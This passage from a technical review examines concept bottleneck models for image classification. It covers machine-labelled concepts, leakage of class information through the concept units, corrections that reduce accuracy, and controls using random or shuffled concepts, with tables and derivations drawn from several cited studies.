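| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The second main finding is that accurate predictions do not indicate good concepts. On CUB, the label-free model identified birds about as well as the model trained on human labels (0.68 against 0.69), but its concept AUC was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the model trained on human labels. VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free model but was worse at identifying birds. The label-free model was probably accurate because its backbone had already learned to recognise the 200 species. LaBo, the only model without that backbone, scored 0.27 at identifying birds.

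The average AUC of 0.17 is odd because guessing should score 0.5. A score that low would mean that the detectors usually rated images without a concept above images with it. The researchers may have calculated the area under the precision-recall curve instead, where guessing scores roughly the share of images that have the concept. Every Shapes3d scene has exactly five of the 42 concepts, so guessing would average about 0.12, and 0.17 would be plausible for a poor detector. The models' order is still informative, but the numbers shouldn't be read as ordinary AUCs.

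VLG-CBM's leakage of 0.92 on CelebA is very high. For every set of CelebA concepts, the computed values predicted gender at least as well as the true ones. A score of 0.92 therefore implies an average F₁ of at least 0.92 over all the classifiers, including those that used only a few attributes almost unrelated to gender. Nearly every unit must have contained information about gender, whatever its name.

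The Naïve baseline's 0.99 is harder to interpret. It implies an average F₁ of at least 0.99, but the model reached only 0.95 with all its concepts. Either the leakage classifiers did better than the model's own final layer, or one of the figures is wrong. Some leakage is expected for this baseline, because the prompt stated the person's gender before asking LLaVA about lipstick or a moustache.

Leakage can also be low when a model's concepts are inaccurate. The label-free model scored 0.01 on CUB, though its concepts hardly matched their names. If Debole and colleagues used the species-level labels that Koh and colleagues had made by majority vote, the true attributes would almost identify the species by themselves, so the computed ones could hardly predict it better.

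The standard CBM is also hard to compare with the three published methods. On Shapes3d and CelebA, the label-free model and VLG-CBM used a frozen CLIP network, while the standard CBM trained part of a different network, so the labels were not the only difference. The Naïve baseline is a better comparison because it used the same type of network as the standard CBM. With LLaVA's labels in place of human ones, concept AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on CelebA and from 0.91 to 0.43 on CUB. Machine labels seem to have made the concepts worse, though the size of the effect for the other methods is less certain.

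### The necktie

Debole and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male celebrities from female ones. Suppose a photograph shows a man in an open-necked shirt. The "wearing necktie" unit responds to his short hair and square jaw with a value of 2. Its weight towards "male" is 1.5, so it adds 3 to the score. The other concepts add up to −1, which leaves a total of 2. The model correctly predicts "male", but the main reason in its explanation is a necktie he isn't wearing.

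A reader who sees only this explanation has little reason to doubt it, because neckties are good evidence and the answer is right. If she looks at the photograph and sets the necktie to 0, the total falls to −1 and the answer becomes "female". Her correction is accurate, but it also removes the model's information about the face.

An unnamed unit would have been less misleading. If she had been told that "concept 17" was the main reason, she would have had to look at examples, and might have noticed that many of the men weren't wearing ties. With the label "necktie", she can skip that step. She also knows what neckties are, so she may wrongly expect the model to do worse on beach photographs or to be easy to fool with a tie. The mistake with the strainer was easier to catch because the model's prediction was wrong too, which gave somebody a reason to look for the hat.

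### When corrections make the answer worse

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial datasets in which they knew every concept and the exact rule connecting it to the answer. In one, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using body parts such as the head, feet and knees. The researchers corrected the concepts for robots whose predicted type seemed likely to change. An ordinary network was 88% accurate on this task.

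| Concepts | Source of labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those used by the rule | True values | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator might list | True values | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Those an annotator might list | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | CLIP | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The second and third rows use the same concepts, yet correcting them raised one model's accuracy and sharply lowered the other's. To find out why, the researchers repeated the corrections but replaced each model's graded scores with its own answers rounded to "yes" or "no", which left every answer unchanged. The third model's accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 with the true values. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the graded scores, which suggests that the model was relying on leaked information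 in them.

A label-free model has no fixed score that means "yes", so Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the model's score with one near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. A less extreme value might do less harm. The robot pictures were also only 32 pixels wide and unlike most photographs, which probably made CLIP's labels worse than usual.

But the same problem appeared with real photographs. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered that of a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%. These figures come from a single run. On a dataset of skin lesions, corrections raised accuracy by 14.8 points with clinicians' concepts and lowered it by 0.9 points with label-free ones. Someone who never planned to correct the bird model would clearly prefer the label-free version, but it would not suit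 someone who wants to step in when the model misidentifies concepts in a photograph, because the corrections made it much less accurate.

Annotators with similar average accuracy can also differ in how much their corrections help. With the robots, a simulated expert and a language model each got about 80% of the concepts right when they corrected the model, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect ones and the language model's only 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over all the concepts, while the language model was guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Machine labels are likely to have uneven errors like this, because a vision-language model that can't recognise something will usually fail on it in every image.

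### Where machine labels are worth having

The best argument for these methods is that collecting human labels is often infeasible. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so labelling each one for 4,505 concepts would take more than 5 billion annotations. At one second per annotation, one person would have to work nonstop for about 170 years. Oikarinen and colleagues' slowest training run took 20 hours on one graphics processor.

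Machine labelling can also be applied to specialised subjects. Oikarinen and colleagues warned that their method might do badly on medical images, where CLIP is weaker. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) therefore used a version of CLIP trained on medical images to label a set of chest x-rays that had no concept labels. GPT-4o generated the concepts, and a clustering step divided each concept's scores into "yes" and "no". This seems a sensible improvement, but it is hard to know how well it worked without human labels for those concepts.

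Newer designs have also made the explanations more appealing. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two layers of concepts, which can first recognise a dog by general features and then a Tibetan mastiff by more specific ones. It was 75.5% accurate on ImageNet, 3.6 percentage points better than the original label-free model. Fifty people compared the two models' explanations for 35 images. On average, they rated the new explanations 3.39 out of 5 for helping them understand the classification, against 2.85 for the older ones, but rated both almost equally for accuracy. However, people rating an explanation's accuracy can judge only whether the named features match the picture. The faulty necktie explanation would probably have scored well if the man in the photograph had been wearing a tie.

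A more basic problem is that raw CLIP scores mean little to a reader. A concept's scores may vary only between 0.1 and 0.3 across a whole dataset. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a reader can see whether a score is high for that dataset. The rescaled score still doesn't show whether the concept is present, since the most hat-like picture would score 1 even in a dataset with no hats. Bénard and colleagues also replace the linear layer with a non-linear one that uses few concepts, arguing that a linear layer encourages correlated concepts to compensate for one another.

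Better annotators should help most directly. The best evidence is VLG-CBM's results on CUB, where Grounding DINO's labels were good. Its concept AUC, disentanglement and impurity were all far closer to the standard CBM's than those of any other machine-labelled model. Debole and colleagues chose a small version of LLaVA to save computing time, and current vision-language models would probably recognise a necktie more reliably, so the figures for annotation quality may be out of date. Better annotators are less likely to eliminate leakage, since the standard CBM scored 0.41 on CelebA with human labels.

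A vision-language model's labels would be easier to trust if somebody checked a sample. A radiologist who labelled 100 x-rays for each of 30 concepts would make 3,000 judgements, which is a few days' work. She could then find the concepts that the model labelled little better than chance, and remove them or label more examples herself.

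## How well meaningless concepts predict

In several popular bottleneck designs, accuracy hardly falls when researchers replace the concepts with nonsense and train the same model again. High accuracy in these designs is therefore weak evidence that the concepts capture something relevant, and it can't replace having an expert check a sample of the labels, which can take several days.

### Rebuilding a classifier from nonsense

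CLIP represents each image and each phrase as an embedding, a list of d numbers rescaled to a standard length. It scores a phrase for an image by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each phrase therefore defines a direction in the space of embeddings, and its score is a linear function of the image's embedding. The concept units in Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model are also linear functions of an embedding.

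Suppose d = 2, and a good classifier says "cat" when z₁ − z₂ is positive and "truck" otherwise. A bottleneck replaces z₁ and z₂ with scores for two irrelevant phrases, "parliament" and "Tuesday", whose directions happen to be (1, 2) and (3, 1):

s₁ = z₁ + 2z₂, s₂ = 3z₁ + z₂.

The final layer can then give "parliament" a weight of −0.8 and "Tuesday" a weight of 0.6:

0.6s₂ − 0.8s₁ = (1.8 − 0.8)z₁ + (0.6 − 1.6)z₂ = z₁ − z₂.

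This is the original classifier. A photograph with the embedding (3, 1) scores 5 for "parliament" and 10 for "Tuesday". After weighting, these give 6 − 4 = 2, so the answer is "cat". The model's explanation would be that the picture scores high for "Tuesday" and not too high for "parliament".

The trick fails only if the two directions lie on the same line, like (1, 2) and (2, 4), because the second score then just repeats the first. Two random directions have zero probability of doing this. In general, one can stack d random directions as the rows of a matrix W, so that the scores are s = Wz. The rows are almost surely independent of one another, so W has an inverse, and any linear classifier w · z + b equals

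(W⁻ᵀw) · s + b.

A linear layer can therefore exactly reproduce any linear classifier on the embedding from d meaningless scores. Training may not find this solution, especially if a penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. The argument also doesn't cover concepts that the encoder rounds to yes or no, since rounding discards information.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a version for fewer directions. With k random concepts and the best possible final layer, the average squared error in copying the classifier's score is at most

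λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

when k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. In the cat example, ‖w‖² is 2. If z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the error is 2 with no concepts, 1 on average with one random concept, and 0 with two.

### Sixty-four phrases from a dictionary

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, used phrases sampled from a general English dictionary as concepts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary bottleneck with 64 such phrases was about 90% accurate, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on the 512-dimensional CLIP embedding.

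The theorem limits the error in copying the classifier's exact scores, and using 64 directions out of 512 would lower that limit by only an eighth. But accuracy requires only that the right class score highest. The average embeddings of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, and 64 random scores are probably enough to preserve most of those differences.

Wang and Paschke's own design replaces the single layer of concepts with a decision tree. One node might separate animals from vehicles, and a later one cats from dogs. Each node has its own concepts and assigns a probability to each branch, and the model multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class. With 64 random phrases split among four nodes, the tree was 75% accurate. With 64 at every node, it was almost as accurate as the ordinary bottleneck. This suggests that the tree predicts less accurately from random phrases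 mainly because each decision uses fewer of them.

The next table compares nonsense with relevant phrases. The number of concepts is in brackets, and UCF-101 contains images of human actions.

| Dataset | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, LaBo's phrases | Tree, random | Tree, relevant phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (60) | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 68.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 72.3% |
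| UCF-101 (202) | 79.2% | 84.6% | 72.8% | 84.6% |
| CUB (400) | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| TinyImageNet (400) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% |

In the ordinary bottleneck, relevant phrases raised accuracy over nonsense phrases by less than two points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but by 13 on the birds. Wang and Paschke take the tree's larger gains as a sign that it relies more on what the phrases mean. However, the tree gains more because it does worse with nonsense, and with relevant phrases it is hardly more accurate than LaBo.

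Part of the gain also comes from selecting the phrases whose scores best predicted the classes. The dictionary phrases apparently went through no such selection. With relevant phrases picked at random, the tree was only 81.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, so most of its advantage over the dictionary phrases came from the selection. On UCF-101, it was 81.8% accurate with randomly picked relevant phrases, and most of the advantage came from relevance. Selecting the dictionary phrases in the same way would make a fairer control.

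### A cap on the number of concepts

To compare bottlenecks that use equally few concepts, Srivastava and colleagues measure the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weights per class. They chose an NEC of 5 as their main setting because a person can easily inspect that many concepts. The table shows accuracy at this setting. LaBo works only with CLIP, so it has no figures for the other networks.

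| Dataset and network | Random directions | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ImageNet network | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| CUB, bird network | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

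With CLIP, the cap works as intended, and random directions are much less accurate than VLG-CBM. The last row is much less reassuring, because when the underlying network had already learned to recognise the birds, random directions were 15 points more accurate than the label-free model, even with only five directions per species.

One reason is that the final layer could be trained to use any five of the 512 random directions for each species. That allows almost 300 billion possible sets, and some will suit a given species by chance. The cap also applies to each species separately. To name a bird, the model compares the scores of all 200 species, which have about 1,000 non-zero weights between them, so a single prediction can depend on all 512 directions. A cap makes each species' score short enough to read, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts in it mean anything.

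Capping the number of concepts per class does fix a different problem. Explanations often list only the concepts that contributed most, and without a cap, a list of the top five can leave out whatever decided the answer. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the bird dataset by keeping each class's five largest weights and deleting the rest. This changed 49% of the label-free model's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.1% of VLG-CBM's, which they had trained under the cap.

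### Shuffled labels

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) kept the concept names but gave each training photograph the concept labels of another, so a truck might get a frog's labels. This shuffle preserved how often each label occurred and which labels occurred together, but the labels no longer carried any information about the picture. Park then retrained every model. A model that predicts only through the meaning of its concepts should do no better than guessing.

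On CIFAR-100, the label-free model was 64.8% accurate with CLIP's real scores and 65.3% accurate with shuffled ones. A hard bottleneck, which passes on only yes-or-no values, fell from 62.0% to 1.0%, the same accuracy as guessing. The label-free model's units are linear functions of a frozen embedding, so fitting them to meaningless targets produces arbitrary directions, and the final layer can find the classes from those.

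The label-free model's units are not always meaningless, since those trained on the real scores do follow CLIP. Units trained on shuffled scores can't, so Oikarinen and colleagues' filter, which removes units that agree too little with CLIP, would have deleted every shuffled concept. Park had to switch the filter off for the test. The filter would therefore have exposed a problem that could not be detected from the model's accuracy.

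Leakage is also possible with hard concepts. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 classes, so a network whose answers were unconstrained could use them to encode the class. In Park's experiment, the concept labels seem to have constrained the answers too much for this.

Park also corrected the concepts of models trained on the real labels. After 50 corrections in random order on CIFAR-10, the hard bottleneck's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%, while the label-free model's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. Skirzyński and colleagues had seen similar damage when they set scores near the ends of their range. Park used a milder value, the average score for images with the same label, but correcting all the concepts still sharply reduced the label-free model's accuracy. The "correct" labels in this test also came from CLIP, the model's own annotator, so the model was not using the concepts even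 as CLIP labeled them.

### The same problem with human labels

Researchers first found leakage in models with human labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee x-ray models with only one clinical finding at a time in the bottleneck. For the tenth finding, a predictor given the true value had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model, which estimated the finding from the x-ray, had an error of 0.44, nearly as low as its 0.42 with all ten findings. The unit labeled as that one finding therefore carried most of the model's information about the knee. When the researchers trained the two halves of the model independently, the error was 0.79, about the same as with the finding's true value.

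Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a unit. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" missed the legs. The researchers caution that such maps may not suit these models. The bird labels may also partly explain these results. Every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a unit can predict them from anything that identifies the species.

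Mahinpei and colleagues had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4", on data that contained no 3s or 4s. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the model should have done no better than guessing. It was right about 69% of the time, according to *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022). When Lockhart and colleagues ran their own version, the model was right 67% of the time with graded concept values and 51% of the time with yes-or-no values.

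Lockhart and colleagues explain this with four clusters of points. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half of the plane. The clusters are at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their classes are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each half contains both classes equally, so the concept is useless for predicting the class. But a network that has learned the concept will be more confident about points further from the dividing line. It might give the four clusters probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a second classifier can easily learn which probabilities go with which class. In the experiment, graded values gave 86% accuracy and yes-or-no values gave 50%, so the leaked information came entirely from the network's confidence.

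### Putting a number on leakage

The gap that Debole and colleagues measured compares classifiers trained on true and computed concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses a score that follows Parisini and colleagues and compares information instead. For each concept it is

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ is the computed value, c is the true one, I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example with four clusters, the answer is worth one bit and the true concept provides none of it. If the graded value revealed the class perfectly, the score would be 1.

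A low leakage score can be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues compared four types of model. A standard CBM scored 0.052, and two with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. The model with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so no information had to leak through the concepts.

The score is also an average of scores for single concepts, so it would hardly reflect how well the concepts predict together. Each of 512 random phrases may carry very little information about the class of an image, but the derivation for random directions shows that together they can determine the class as well as the whole embedding does.

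### Adding the missing bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective, which doesn't penalise a unit for encoding information beyond its concept. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

The proposed fix adds a penalty for any difference between a unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Suppose two birds both have black wings, and the unit for that concept has a value of 2.6 for one and 3.9 for the other. The penalty pushes both values towards 3, although the difference might have helped to tell the species apart. Training also adds random noise to the values, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

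To test this, the researchers left some known factors out of the concepts and measured how much the units revealed about those factors beyond what the concepts did. Each cell below gives the share of uncertainty about the factors removed by the units, then accuracy on the main task. MPI3D contains images of a robot arm holding objects.

| Dataset | Standard CBM | Light penalty | Medium penalty | Heavy penalty |
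|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 6.7% / 46.0% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% / 100% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.2% / 32.2% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 18.1% / 70.8% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.8% / 77.4% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

On the artificial images, a heavy penalty eliminated the leak, and accuracy collapsed because the remaining concepts carried almost no information about the answer. This is what should happen when a bottleneck passes on only its concepts and they are the wrong ones for the task. But on CIFAR-10, even the heavy penalty barely changed the measured leakage. The paper acknowledges that removing all the extra information is difficult on more varied data. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a related penalty consistently reduced two other leakage scores on three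 datasets of real photographs.

The Shapes3D model with a light penalty identified which of four shapes was shown every time, although the concepts it was allowed to use hardly help with that task. Models limited to yes-or-no concepts were right only about 30% of the time. The lightly penalised model's units must therefore have carried the shape itself. Its measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls and missed the information about shape.

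### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga would regard the collapse in accuracy as a reason not to eliminate leakage. He argues from cases where the concepts are incomplete, meaning that they leave out information in the image that helps predict the answer. He proposes "benign leakage", which requires the model to keep this information separate from the values that a user changes when she corrects a concept, so that her correction doesn't erase it.

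He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 500 extra units with no assigned meaning, and was also trained to minimise the task error when all the named concepts were set to their true values. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well, and correcting those concepts improved the first model's answers.

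He also compared each species' five largest weights. On average, 4.3 of the five were on the same concepts as in the model without extra units, close to the 4.5 shared between two training runs of that model. Without the additional training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way as the one without leakage, and asks why only the one without leakage should count as interpretable.

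One answer is that the five largest weights may not decide the prediction. The leaky model gained almost 26 points, and the 500 unnamed units are the obvious source. Each unit can have a small weight even if together they contribute a lot, as the concepts outside the top five did in the label-free model and LaBo. Deleting all but the five largest weights here, as Srivastava and colleagues did, would show how many predictions depend on the rest. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts the worry that leaked information can include misleading correlations, such as a bird's usual background, but considers it a problem for neural networks in general.

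The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes an extra unit to hold useful information that the concepts lack, so that the named units can represent only their concepts. This extra unit resembles the unnamed units in Espinosa Zarlenga's model and the free component in van Sprang and colleagues' forecaster. Hiding the extra information inside a unit called "tumour grade" seems hard to defend. If the information is in a separate component, a user can at least see how much of the answer has no explanation.

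### What nonsense can't imitate

These controls show that accuracy alone is not evidence that concepts mean something, at least when a linear layer combines many graded scores. Oikarinen and colleagues' 72.0% on ImageNet shows that their bottleneck loses little accuracy, but it doesn't show whether "a hat" detects hats. Clearly higher accuracy than the same number of meaningless concepts, selected in the same way, is better evidence. VLG-CBM has such a lead with CLIP on the bird images, except that the selection was not the same. Even then, a phrase may help only because CLIP associates it with the right species.

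Meaningless concepts are much less likely to pass a test that involves intervention, because nobody can correct the value of "Tuesday" for a photograph of a cat without knowing what the correct value is. When Rao and colleagues kept only the features named after birds, their classifier improved on land birds photographed over water. If they had shuffled the names first, they would have kept an arbitrary mixture of bird and background features, and the improvement would probably have disappeared. Shuffling the names would be an easy control to add to any experiment that relies on them.

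Tests with people also remain useful evidence of interpretability if they include a nonsense condition. Wang and colleagues' study of BotCL included random scribbles, and few participants found a phrase to describe them. The studies that showed people a name and asked whether it fitted a concept would be more convincing if some names had been deliberately wrong.

A concept like the hour of day means the same thing whether or not it helps to forecast electricity use, but a component trained towards it still has to be tested to see whether it represents the hour. Van Sprang and colleagues could train their forecaster towards shuffled hours and repeat the experiment with wrong timestamps. The forecaster would probably be about as accurate as before, since a network trained towards no concept did just as well. But copying in the component's values from the correct timestamps should no longer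 repair the forecasts made from wrong ones, unless the component had learned the time anyway.
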